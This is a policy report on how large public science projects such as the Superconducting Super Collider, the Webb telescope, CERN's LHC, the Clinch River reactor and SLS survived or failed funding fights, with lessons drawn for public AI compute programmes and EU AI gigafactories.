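Politics made it almost impossible to give the full-sized collider to Fermilab. The project would cost more than $5 billion and bring more than 2,000 skilled jobs, so Congress would not let one state have it without a contest. The department had to open it to every state with a suitable site and be seen to choose by objective criteria. A cheaper machine could have passed as an upgrade to an existing laboratory. By making the collider larger, physicists made it likely that they would have to build a new laboratory on empty land.

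This argument has several problems. In the 1980s few theorists expected the Higgs boson to be as light as it turned out to be, so a small machine would have looked like a gamble. Riordan concedes that the 1983 design probably could not have found the Higgs without an upgrade. A medium-sized machine would have been close in energy to the one that CERN, the European physics laboratory, was planning, and Congress might have asked why Americans did not join that project instead.

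Smaller projects at existing laboratories were not always safe either. Isabelle, a collider under construction at Brookhaven on Long Island, had trouble with its magnets in the early 1980s. Reagan's science adviser told the department's panel of physicists that he would support the far larger Super Collider if they recommended cancelling Isabelle. The physicists agreed unanimously to give up the half-built machine, but Congress later cancelled the Super Collider too.

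Riordan also suggests, in *Could a different approach have saved the Superconducting Super Collider?* (2023), that the builders could have put a simpler electron collider in the Texas tunnel first and developed the difficult proton magnets while physicists used it. CERN did this with the tunnel that now holds its Large Hadron Collider. The Texas project would have had working scientists to defend it much earlier, though it would still have needed the tunnel.

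### The near-cancellation of the James Webb telescope

In July 2011 the House subcommittee that funds NASA proposed to give the James Webb Space Telescope, the planned successor to Hubble, no money for the coming year. AIP's *Schiff Amendment to Provide FY 2012 Funding for James Webb Space Telescope* (2011) reports that the full appropriations committee rejected an attempt to restore $200 million. The committee blamed "chronic and deeply rooted management problems" and wanted to make an example of the telescope. NASA's new cost estimate that year was $8.7 billion, $3.6 billion above the previous one, and the launch had slipped from 2014 to 2018.

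Congress restored the telescope's funding in November, giving it $529.6 million, Scientific American's *Funds Restored to Build the James Webb Space Telescope* reports. Its most important defender was Senator Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, where NASA was building it. She chaired the Senate subcommittee that funds NASA and later told the telescope's staff "I saved you from the Tea Party", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Mikulski to JWST Workforce*. The telescope's mirrors, its hardest parts, were finished by then. In *Concerted Effort Underway to Save Webb Telescope*, Lucibella (2011) thinks an outcry from scientists may have saved it. The American Physical Society's board asked Congress to keep funding it, although other space scientists had begun to organise against cuts to their own programmes.

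The telescope counts against several simple theories. It had serious overruns, bad management and no obvious military purpose, and at $8.7 billion it was about as expensive on paper as the collider. Its workforce was also fairly small. Mikulski counted 2,000 jobs in July and, according to Physics Today's *Senate approves funding of Webb telescope* (2011), 1,200 in November. The station had employed at least twice as many people in California alone. Having foreign partners did not stop the House committee either. The industry minister of Canada, one of the partners, seemed surprised by the news, according to a newspaper report quoted in the blog post *Tracking Costs for the James Webb Telescope* (2011).

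The collider and the telescope both had a powerful senator on the right committee, so that alone does not explain why only the telescope survived. Johnston saved the collider in 1992 and got its full funding into the negotiated bill in 1993. The difference may lie in how the House voted. Boehlert and his allies forced votes on the collider by itself, and when a few negotiators put the money back, members were angry at being overruled. In 2011, Mikulski and her House counterpart settled the telescope's future in private negotiations. The House then approved a package for NASA and several other agencies by 298 to 121, so members who disliked the telescope could not reject it without rejecting everything else. NASA paid for the rescue partly with cuts to Earth science, planetary science and astrophysics.

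### Inferences for public compute

Three American cases with at least eight possible causes cannot show which cause mattered most. Almost anything that differed between the station and the collider would "explain" the result. The cases are better at ruling things out. Cost overruns are survivable, excellent science is not enough, and $2 billion already spent did not stop Congress from abandoning a project that was one-fifth complete. (The station had about $10 billion behind it by 1992, so larger sums may offer more protection.)

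Supporters of public compute should be careful about relying on the jobs argument. A shared supercomputer benefits other regions mainly through researchers who log in from their own universities. Those benefits are more like the collider's grants to 90 universities, which did little to protect it, than the station's contracts. A programme could copy NASA and place hardware or contracts in more districts, but this would probably raise the cost. A project with enough contractors behind it can also continue after it no longer serves its original purpose.

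Powerful patrons help a project but are hard to keep. The collider's Texas patrons had left their posts within about five years of the choice of site, and a compute programme that needs new chips every five or six years would have to find new patrons repeatedly.

Riordan's advice may suit computers better than colliders. An accelerator ring is useless until it is complete, whereas a supercomputer can open in stages at a university that already has staff and a power supply. Britain plans to open its £750 million machine in stages, so the machine should have users while the government is still paying for construction. But the government has also invited institutions across the country to compete for it, much as the Department of Energy did with the collider. A project small enough to avoid such a contest may be too small for the largest AI experiments.

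Stretching out the spending would be a poor way to rescue such a machine. Overheads would continue during the delay, as they did with the collider, and the chips already installed would age while the builders waited for money to buy the rest.

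## CERN's protection from annual budgets, and plans to copy it for AI

While Congress argued over the collider in Texas, CERN was planning a smaller one near Geneva, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). It also went well over budget, but CERN finished it and used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN has existed since 1954, and people who want a lasting public institution for AI often propose copying it.

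### How the treaty works

A treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), binds CERN's 25 member states. The treaty restricts the laboratory to research on high-energy particles and closely related work. CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or make them generally available. An amendment needs written acceptance from every member state, so a new government in one country cannot redirect the laboratory to other work on its own.

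Each CERN member contributes in proportion to its net national income, which is roughly what residents earn after an allowance for wear on buildings and machinery. CERN averages this income over the latest three years with figures. The Council, CERN's governing body, can cap a country's share or adjust it for special circumstances, such as low income per head. In 2026 members owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN's list of contributions. Germany pays 20.4% of this, Britain 15.1% and France 13.0%.

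The formula sets each member's share of CERN's budget, but not the total. Each year the director-general submits estimates by 1 September, and the Council adopts a budget for the next calendar year by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. CERN is protected because one government can do little alone to cut its budget. For Germany to save 10 million francs, the Council would have to cut the whole budget by about 49 million, and the other members would lose 39 million francs' worth of research that they may want to keep.

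Each member has one vote, whatever it pays. Riordan reports that the Council generally works by consensus, especially on major projects. Large contributors also have some formal weight. According to CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010), the committee that recommends the contribution scale needed the support of two-thirds of members, together paying at least 51% of the contributions. At 2026 shares, Germany, Britain and France together would fall half a percentage point short of blocking a decision under that rule.

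Leaving CERN takes between one and two years, because a member's withdrawal takes effect at the end of the calendar year after the one in which it gives written notice. A government that gave notice at any time in 2027 would owe contributions until the end of 2028, so a new minister cannot use withdrawal to save money in the current budget. Under CERN's Convention, a departing country also gives up its claim to any surplus if the organisation is later dissolved, and countries that join late must pay towards equipment that the others have already bought. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the laboratory carried on without it.

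One or two years' notice is still short for a machine that takes decades to plan and build. The Council can therefore set a minimum period of participation in a new programme and a spending limit for that period, and any participating member can then veto a change to either. The penalties for not paying are weaker. A member loses its vote only when it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, although the other members can expel it by a two-thirds majority.

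CERN also keeps its costs down by building new machines out of old ones at the same site. The LHC occupies a 27-kilometre tunnel that CERN dug for an earlier collider, and Riordan credits this practice with saving money and keeping an experienced team together. CERN therefore rarely has to request funding for a whole laboratory at once, as the American physicists did in Texas.

### How the LHC survived its overrun

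In September 2001, five years after the LHC's final approval, CERN's managers revealed that it would cost 850 million francs more than the 2.6 billion allotted. CERN blamed the way the original budget treated contingencies, according to Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001). Riordan, using a different starting point, says the cost rose by over 50%, from 2.8 billion francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. With labour and in-kind contributions, the total came to nearly $10 billion.

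The matter went to the Council, where the member states' research ministries were represented. CERN Courier reported at the time that the director-general set up five task forces to find savings and better ways of managing resources, and that CERN appointed a programme controller. The Council also ordered an outside review, chaired by Robert Aymar, who directed the international fusion project ITER. CERN asked the reviewers to examine the LHC and the rest of its scientific programme, and to send the Council an interim report in March 2002 and a final one in June.

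The reviewers recommended detailed spending records, clearer responsibilities for managers, a reserve for unexpected costs and the transfer of staff to the LHC. By then CERN was "slashing programs that do not directly support" the LHC, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002). CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002) reports that the plan sent to the Council in June included cuts to research already under way. Scientific American's *Particle physics faces its next great decision*, an opinion article by a physicist who wants CERN to build a larger collider, says the laboratory shed about 800 permanent staff during the LHC's construction.

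The Council could have stopped the LHC, but no opponent in a national parliament could force a separate vote on it, as Sherwood Boehlert did with the Super Collider. Nor could a parliamentary committee make CERN's director-general testify under oath. In this respect the LHC's rescue resembled that of the James Webb telescope, which a few senior members of Congress settled in private. Scientists in other fields also had a say much earlier at CERN, because the ministries on the Council pay for their work too, and CERN had to deal with these scientists' objections before it got approval. American physicists who disliked the Super Collider could only complain in newspapers and congressional hearings.

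It is hard to tell how much this structure helped the LHC survive. The LHC was easier to save than the Super Collider, whose estimated cost more than doubled. The LHC also had an existing tunnel, an experienced project manager and contributions from several non-member countries. The two projects might have met the same fates even if Congress had been funding the LHC and the CERN Council had been funding the Super Collider.

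When CERN ran short of money despite its protections, it saved its main machine partly by cutting back its smaller programmes. Safety research could easily be one of the smaller programmes at an AI institution modelled on CERN. A treaty that protected only the institution's total budget would not stop managers from taking safety researchers' chips to finish the flagship project.

### What the members get to refuse

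The arrangement that gives CERN this stability also makes its decisions slow. In 1984, European physicists chose a proton collider in the existing tunnel as their long-range plan. The Council first approved the collider, the LHC, in 1994 and gave final approval in 1996, after CERN had found money outside its membership. The machine started in 2008. CERN's narrow mission also kept it from taking up a more popular subject to attract funds.

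The system also depends on goodwill, particularly from the largest contributors. Britain once wanted to spend less on CERN, so it had the Council set up a review. The reviewers advised cutting 500 of the laboratory's 3,500 staff within two years, but Turney points out in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* that paying them to leave would have raised costs in the short term.

Members have much more power over a new machine than over the existing budget. CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider, which would smash electrons into positrons in a new 91-kilometre tunnel to measure the Higgs boson precisely. The tunnel could later house a more powerful proton collider. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) gives the cost as 15.3 billion francs, or about $19 billion. That is more than twelve years of the members' current contributions. CERN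 cannot cover it from its normal budget and needs several billion extra francs.

In May 2026 the Council voted unanimously to make the new collider its preferred next project, a choice of scientific strategy that did not commit anyone to fund it. By 2028, CERN plans to have the information needed for a decision, including a funding plan and the results of public consultations in France and Switzerland (CERN, 2026). The French debate ran from June to October 2026 and covered the project's environmental and local effects as well as its science, according to *Projet FCC du CERN* (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026).

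Germany, the largest contributor, has been the most openly sceptical. In *Current view to FC @ CERN* (Lilienthal, 2024), an official at the research ministry called the collider "not affordable" and put Germany's share of the investment at €4–5 billion. A 21% share of the estimate at the time would have been a little over €3 billion, so the ministry apparently added a large allowance for risk. It also expected the machine to cost more than 1.3 billion francs a year to run, which is more than all the members together pay CERN today. The ministry promised constant funding at best, citing climate spending, defence and limits on government borrowing. By contrast, a statement by the German particle physics community gives the collider the highest priority.

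CERN is looking for money elsewhere. In *Regrouping for success* (2026), Council president Costas Fountas lists €3 billion in the European Commission's draft budget for 2028–34 and €860 million in private pledges. Together they would cover about a quarter of the cost, but the EU money is only proposed. It is supposed to come through "moonshots", a new kind of EU research project. In *Horizon Europe 2028–2034*, a position paper on the draft, the German Federal Government complains that nobody has yet defined what a moonshot is, how to choose one or who would pay for it.

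Riordan (2026), in *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky*, thinks CERN needs a cheaper alternative. Supporters had hoped that countries outside CERN would pay a third of the cost. For the LHC, such countries paid just under 12% of the cost of materials, in a friendlier period of world politics. The main options are these:

| Machine | New tunnel | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Future Circular Collider, first stage | 91 km | 15.3 billion francs (about €16 billion) |
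| Reduced version of the same machine | 91 km | about 13 billion francs |
| Linear electron–positron collider | 11–34 km | roughly €10 billion |
| Electron–positron collider in the LHC tunnel | none | under €5 billion |

The reduced version saves only about 15%, because excavation accounts for more than a third of the cost. Karl Jakobs, who led the drafting of the strategy, told Physics Today that the cheaper types of collider would do less science, so physicists would consider them only if there was not enough money even for the reduced version. Some member states have asked for an analysis of the options to help with their approval procedures. CERN will provide one on paper, but Fountas reports that the Council did not support developing an alternative in parallel. CERN may therefore have no other machine ready to build if the money does not appear by 2028.

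In October 2026 CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was still lobbying governments, and Germany was still hesitant, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). CERN has work for another 15 years whatever its members decide, because the LHC closed in the summer of 2026 for an upgrade and should run again from 2030 to 2041.

In 2020 CERN named an electron–positron collider as its highest priority for a new machine, and it hopes for a decision in 2028. A computing centre could not wait that long, because eight years is longer than the whole planned life of Isambard-AI. An AI institution that needed a new agreement among governments for every generation of chips would spend most of its life waiting for one, as CERN is now.

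### Different things called a "CERN for AI"

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" have had very different purposes. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an international research effort like CERN to tackle problems too large for university laboratories and of little interest to companies. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open AI datasets, petitioned for a public supercomputer with about 100,000 AI chips, which researchers would use to build open models and study their safety. The same year, researchers led by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind described a possible international safety project with large amounts of compute and access to the most advanced models. They warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building those models.

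European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does, with the stated aim of Europe leading in AI innovation. Both her proposal and LAION's call for scale and public money, but they would produce different institutions. A project meant to make Europe competitive would have to train a leading model to succeed, which LAION's supercomputer would not need to do.

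The most detailed European plan combines several of these aims. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues set it out in *CERN for AI*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They propose an institution whose core mission is to solve the scientific problem of making AI trustworthy. It would pursue several lines of research at once and have one central site for staff and one to five computing sites. Companies could build on its basic research and, after screening, help pay for it. Like-minded countries outside the EU could join. The plan's promised benefits also include new start-ups, a stronger European economy and better defences against cyberattacks.

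Giving the institution competitive compute would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Per year, that is eight or nine times what CERN's members now pay. The total is about twice the price of the Future Circular Collider, which CERN would build over more than a decade. The money would still not buy a dominant machine. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $44 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for slightly less than one gigawatt of data centre, and Juijn and colleagues cite reports from 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a five-gigawatt one.

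The proposed legal form is an EU joint undertaking, which the EU sets up under its own law to run a programme with partners. EuroHPC, which buys Europe's public supercomputers, already has this form. A joint undertaking would be quicker to create than a new treaty organisation, but it would lack much of what protects CERN. A formula like CERN's would bind countries only if the founding rules included one, and the EU's share would depend on its seven-year budgets. The German Federal Government wants member states to have a say in whether existing EU research partnerships, which include joint undertakings, are continued, merged or ended. CERN's members can also agree to dissolve it, but no budget cycle requires them to consider doing so.

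### Where the comparison breaks down

CERN does not compete with companies to discover particles, and after Congress cancelled the Super Collider, anyone who wanted to work at the highest energies had to go there. AI researchers have many other options. Juijn and colleagues report that some companies offer leading researchers millions of dollars in shares, and that only 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there. In 2024 EuroHPC's eight supercomputers held about 32,000 AI chips, most of them from an older generation, while Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of the year.

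Supporters of the plan see this gap as the reason to pool money, since no single European government or company could afford to compete. They also argue that Europe should not rely on foreign, for-profit companies to make AI safe. The second argument seems stronger, because researchers can study how to detect deception in a model, or remove a dangerous ability from it, without owning the world's largest computer. If the institution had to match the leading companies, it would have to keep raising its spending as they raised theirs, and it would become another competitor in a race that worries safety researchers. Its managers would then have the same reasons as any other developer to put the next model ahead of safety work.

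CERN's narrow mission also makes it easier for countries to cooperate. They can share results freely because nobody expects a measurement of the Higgs boson to have military or commercial value. An institution that trained powerful AI models would have to keep some of them secret, and its members would have to trust one another with them. Juijn and colleagues propose openness where it is responsible and several levels of security elsewhere. That is sensible, but it leaves whoever runs the institution to make hard decisions, most of which CERN's Council avoids because of its Convention. For example, a French company might want a model that a Polish ministry considers too dangerous to release, and the plan's aims of economic growth and safety would support opposite answers.

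Giving each country one vote may also be a poor fit for an institution with military and commercial importance. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a better model for an international AI project. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, which made the arrangement more acceptable to the United States, the largest investor. Intelsat lasted for decades as an intergovernmental body, but its members privatised it in 2001. A similar change of ownership could put an AI institution's safety programme at risk.

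The LHC's tunnel dates from the 1980s and should still be in use in 2041. Like CERN, an AI institution could reuse its buildings and power connections, but not its chips, which last only a few years.

CERN's way of sharing costs might suit AI hardware better than it suits colliders. It gives the laboratory a fairly steady income of over a billion francs a year but makes it hard to find 15 billion for one project. Unlike a collider, a computing centre of constant size has few enormous bills and mostly needs regular payments to replace some of its chips each year. Governments that committed to such payments could keep a respectable research machine running for a long time, but not near the frontier, because a steady budget buys a shrinking share of the world's compute when companies are spending more every year. That would be a serious failure for a project meant to make Europe competitive,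 but a smaller one for a centre that studies open-weight models.

A treaty can be agreed fairly quickly, which weakens the objection that one would take too long. European governments agreed to set up a provisional council for CERN in February 1952, signed the Convention in July 1953 and brought it into force in September 1954, less than three years after they began. Those governments had little money and had recently been at war, but they were agreeing on one laboratory with a narrow purpose. Governments considering the various plans for a "CERN for AI" would first have to agree on what the institution was for.

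## How contractors and large customers come to control public projects

A treaty like CERN's protects a laboratory from governments that want to spend less. Public projects can also go wrong because someone wants the spending to continue regardless of what it produces.

The process usually starts innocently, when an agency signs contracts to build something and the contractors hire staff and subcontractors. If the case for the project then weakens, cancelling it would save each taxpayer a few dollars at most, and most taxpayers will never hear of the project. The contractors would lose a great deal, and they know which politicians to call. Those politicians want to keep the jobs in their districts, so they defend the project for reasons that have little to do with its purpose.

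If costs rise as well, the agency often has to find the money within its own budget. Research is easy to cut because grants are small and the people who hold them have little political influence. Suppose an agency spends $400 million a year on a machine and $100 million on related research. If the machine's costs rise by 20% and the agency's total budget stays fixed, research funding falls by $80 million, or four-fifths.

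Cutting other programmes to finish a large project does not by itself prove capture. CERN cut smaller programmes to finish the LHC, and NASA cut other science to finish the Webb telescope, but both machines went on to do the science that justified building them. Powerful contractors put a project at risk of capture, but it may never happen.

A large customer can gain control without lobbying anyone. If one company pays for most of a machine's time, the operator has good commercial reasons to run that company's jobs first and buy the chips it prefers.

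### Six American technology programmes

The best-known study of the problem is *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991), in which five economists present case histories of six federal programmes: communications satellites, photovoltaics (solar cells), the supersonic transport (a passenger aircraft), the space shuttle, the breeder reactor and synthetic fuels. "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that politicians direct to their own districts.

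Linda Cohen summarised the verdicts in an interview with the journalist Anne Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. Only the satellites, which led to a multibillion-dollar industry, were worth their cost. Cohen also counted photovoltaics as a technical success, though the industry was still small. It is now enormous, so that verdict looks too modest. She considered the other four failures because the government kept going in the same way after learning that they probably would not work. She did not blame them for failing to make money, since an experimental programme is meant to find out whether something works.

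Apart from the breeder reactor, the shuttle is the clearest example among the six cases of research money being used for a flagship project. NASA took money from space science to cover the shuttle's overruns. Cohen also thought the government had rushed the shuttle's development, because politicians want results sooner than research can deliver them.

However, not all four failures were cases of capture. Congress stopped the supersonic transport in 1971, so its contractors did not control the project. Funding for alternative energy, in Cohen's words, "dropped like a rock" when oil became cheap and politicians lost interest. The economists also chose which six programmes to study, so those programmes cannot show how common capture is.

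Cohen argued that scientists and officials propose such large projects because they learn that small ones do not last. They seek stability by making a project "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right". A public compute programme that lasts because it is too big to cancel may also be impossible to correct for the same reason.

Cohen proposed separating the institutions that do science from those that develop technology, because agencies make most of their specific trade-offs within a single budget. A compute programme could similarly pay for researchers' grants and support staff from a different account than the machine. That would stop managers from quietly moving the money, but it would also create a small, visible account that a finance ministry could cut separately.

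### The Clinch River reactor

A breeder reactor turns a common form of uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, into plutonium, which can. In principle it makes more fuel than it uses. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to build one at Clinch River in Tennessee to demonstrate the technology commercially. It expected the country to have 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000 and to run short of affordable uranium. (The actual number was 103.)

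*The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) is the most detailed account here. It is a partisan insider's account, because Sokolski campaigned against the reactor and later worked for a senator who was trying to end it.

According to Sokolski, the commission and President Nixon both stood to benefit from the breeder project before it had any contractors. The commission had finished most of its work on enriching uranium and needed something large enough to justify its budget. Nixon wanted a high-technology project that would create jobs, especially as Congress was about to reject the supersonic transport. At a White House meeting, he asked the commission's chairman whether the breeder would be another supersonic transport. The chairman said it would not, and Nixon replied that they would go ahead anyway.

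The first estimate was $400 million, and electric utilities promised $257 million of it. That looked like strong evidence of commercial demand.

Cohen told Michaud that the reasons for building the Clinch River reactor had gone by 1975. Electricity use was growing more slowly, uranium was not scarce, and the boom in ordinary reactors had ended. Cohen thought the government should have gone back to small-scale research, but it spent another eight years trying to build the reactor. As the cost estimates grew, there was too little money for everything, and the government cut back the breeder research that the reactor was supposed to put to use.

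Subcontracts across the country and deals in Congress helped protect the project. According to Sokolski, a majority of House members had received public works for their districts in return for their votes, and feared losing them if they changed sides. Majority leader Howard Baker of Tennessee protected the project in the Senate. President Carter opposed it from 1977, but Congress kept funding it.

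The coalition broke up in the early 1980s. Sokolski persuaded the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had supported the reactor, to oppose it. The foundation's research director hated Baker, so the decisive argument was apparently that the most expensive federal public-works project was in Baker's home state. Other conservatives followed, joining environmentalists who had opposed the reactor for years. An executive at Combustion Engineering, which built conventional reactors, also secretly helped the campaign, fearing that the breeder would need subsidies large enough to in effect nationalise the industry.

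By then the estimated cost had risen to about $8 billion, 20 times the original estimate. If the utilities' contribution had stayed at $257 million, their share would have fallen from almost two-thirds to about 3%. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the project, also found in its own tests that concrete exploded on contact with molten sodium, the reactor's coolant. A steel liner to prevent this would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars more. The department's last plan was to finance the project with loan guarantees, but the Congressional Budget Office found that these would raise the final cost.

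The Senate ended the project in 1983 by 56 votes to 40. Sokolski attributes the result to 16 senators who had previously supported it.

The Clinch River breeder reactor project is good evidence of capture, because its funding continued for eight years after the original reasons for it had gone. But the contractors' protection depended on a coalition that included conservatives who disliked public spending, and it failed once enough of them noticed that they were supporting the kind of spending they opposed. The United States ended up with no breeder reactor and less research than the same money could have funded.

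### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), a large rocket for sending astronauts towards the Moon, has been much harder to cancel. In 2010 President Obama proposed ending Constellation, an earlier Moon programme. Congress responded with a law that ordered NASA to build a new heavy rocket and, where practicable, to use existing contracts, workers and parts from Constellation and the shuttle. The law set a goal of having the rocket's core ready by the end of 2016, but the rocket first flew in November 2022. In March of that year, NASA's inspector general told Congress that each of the first four flights would cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems. In 2025 the White House proposed retiring the rocket after three flights, but Congress funded a fourth and a fifth.

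The rocket's defenders have a reasonable case. The rocket worked on its first flight, sending an uncrewed capsule around the Moon and back. When Congress ordered it, no company had a rocket of that size, and reusing the shuttle's engines and workforce preserved skills that would have been expensive to rebuild. Returning to the Moon takes longer than a presidency, and two earlier attempts ended after a change of president, so perhaps only a programme with contractors in many states could have lasted long enough to fly.

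Contractors clearly benefited from the design that Congress chose for SLS, and their interests probably help explain why the rocket survived after private companies began to offer cheaper launches. It is harder to argue that the rocket was diverted from its purpose, since it was meant to fly to the Moon and did. Capture may have raised the price of a public good without destroying it. For a compute programme, that would be better than cancellation, provided the time set aside for research also survived.

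### What the EU would buy from its gigafactories

The EU's planned AI gigafactories will depend on large customers more than on contractors. In July 2026 the EU invited private consortia to bid for up to seven sites. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put the investment needed for each at €4–5 billion or more. A public promise to buy computing time guarantees a consortium part of its income, which should make it easier to borrow the rest of the money.

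The legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). It limits the EU's purchase to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and member states must at least match what the EU pays. The tender adds a fixed limit for each site, based on the site's size. The table applies both limits to a site with €3 billion of computing infrastructure and counts chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

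| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money committed now | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, if the next budget provides it | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| EU maximum for the €3 billion example | €500 million | €510 million |
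| EU maximum plus equal payment by states | €1 billion | €1.02 billion |

Seventeen percent of €3 billion is €510 million, so the percentage limit applies to the large site and the fixed limit of €500 million to the medium one. In both cases public authorities could buy computing time worth about a third of the infrastructure's cost, but most of that money has not yet been firmly committed. With matching, the commitment is €200 million for the medium site and €400 million for the large one, or 7% and 13% of the €3 billion.

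The EU has committed €1 billion across all seven sites and plans to add €4 billion from its 2028–34 budget, which its members have yet to agree. The Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that the EU was "offering" €10 billion, but that figure includes the uncommitted €4 billion and the states' matching money. It also reported that every site would have at least 100,000 chips, which the tender requires only of the large sites, and only after they expand. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) noted that only about €1 billion was committed. The €30 billion in its headline is about what the consortia would have to spend on computing infrastructure for the EU to pay its full €5 billion under the 17% rule.

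Under the regulation, each authority gets access time in proportion to what it pays, but the number of hours depends on the consortium's price. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, the €400 million of firm funding would buy 200 million hours, or about 4,600 chips running continuously for the five years of payments. That is 11% of a large site's first 40,000 chips and slightly less than the capacity of Isambard-AI. If the site then grew to 100,000 chips with private money alone, the public share would fall below 5%.

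### Who may use the public share

The Joint Undertaking's Governing Board, on which the EU and the participating states sit, sets the conditions for using the EU's share. Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, users must be in a member state or in a country associated with certain EU programmes. Use is free for public bodies, for small and growing companies doing private innovation, and for industrial users whose research already has EU funding. EU-funded research projects get reserved capacity and priority in scheduling. The board can also give free time to European projects, chosen by competition, that build open frontier models. If one type of user gets far too little time relative to demand, the board must correct the imbalance.

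Member states decide how to use the computing time they pay for, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's published Q&A on the scheme. A site funded equally by the EU and one government could therefore have two quite different groups of users.

Helping European companies is one of the scheme's stated aims, so giving them free computing time does not amount to capture. Safety researchers are in a weaker position because the regulation's article on gigafactories sets nothing aside for them, though those at public universities would probably qualify for free access. The article also lets the board write special rules for projects that are strategic for the EU or related to security, which might cover some safety work if the board wanted it to.

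The type of service matters too. In the first contracts, 40% of the public time at large sites and 50% at medium ones is for ready-made AI services, aimed at public administrations and small companies. These include access to finished models and tools for checking compliance with EU law. A researcher who wants to retrain a model and watch how its behaviour changes needs the other part, which provides chips and development software. (The authorities can shift this split by up to ten points in the first contract, and further in later ones.)

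Public jobs will also run alongside those of commercial customers, and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking asks operators to provide a single large block of chips only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. A safety team could be allocated enough computing hours for a large experiment and still be unable to use several thousand chips at once.

### Cloud companies as anchor customers

Public purchases would cover at most about a third of the infrastructure's cost, so each site needs other customers. The tender lets large cloud companies, including American ones, act as "anchor customers" that commit to buying a lot of capacity. They may run their part of the site themselves, and the services they sell from it may not have to meet the EU sovereignty rules that apply to the rest of the facility.

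The EU wants gigafactories partly to reduce its dependence on a few foreign technology companies. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from the European think tank Open Future, points out that those companies are among the few customers large enough to make the sites profitable. European data centre operators already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because such contracts recover the investment faster.

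Bid scoring also favours a safe commercial plan. Financial feasibility counts for 40% of the quality score, twice as much as the site's potential impact on European AI and sovereignty. Bidders must explain how they will widen their customer base over time, but a letter of intent from a large cloud company is worth more to a bank than a promise to find hundreds of small European users.

The EU has included several safeguards. Operators must screen all users, including those of the anchor customers. A public body with representatives of the Commission and the paying states must approve any major change of ownership or purpose and any access agreement with foreign entities that raises security concerns. If a chip supplier joins a consortium, the contract must include stronger protections against conflicts of interest. Prices for the expansion phase are tied to the original bid, with adjustments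 for inflation and chip performance, so an operator cannot simply charge public users more once they depend on the site.

These safeguards let public authorities veto sudden changes but are less useful against gradual ones. If the next EU budget provides little money, the operator can sell the new capacity to its anchor customers without a change of ownership, and it could argue that its purpose is the same.

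So far this is only a risk of capture, because no bidders have won and there are no customers whose influence could be measured. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures.

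### Company gifts to NAIRR and the Genesis Mission

In the United States, companies give computing time and access to their models to public research programmes. Private contributions made up almost three-quarters of the NAIRR pilot's total. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported pledges of $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. Voltage Park, a cloud company, later promised one million hours on H100 chips, according to NSF. Isambard-AI could supply the same number of hours in about eight days.

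The gifts to the Genesis Mission are far larger. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners. On 8 October the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. The October figure may include the July one, so adding them could count some gifts twice.

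The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes federal commitments, which differ from money that Congress has provided. The company figures also need some caution, because a company that values its credits at the price it charges customers is reporting more than the gift costs it, especially if the chips would otherwise have been idle. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Nvidia's billion is spread over five years.

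If a donor withdrew, the effect would depend on what it had given. A laboratory would keep equipment it already owned. Cloud credits would run out, but a team working on an open-weight model could move to another machine after some delay and a lot of tedious software work. If the gift was access to a closed model, the study might end, since no other supplier has that model.

Support from donors can end before the research does, even if they keep their promises. Nvidia's gift to the NAIRR pilot was for two years, according to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*, and a doctorate usually takes longer. A programme that relies on gifts therefore has to persuade its donors to give again every few years, much as a programme that relies on appropriations has to persuade Congress.

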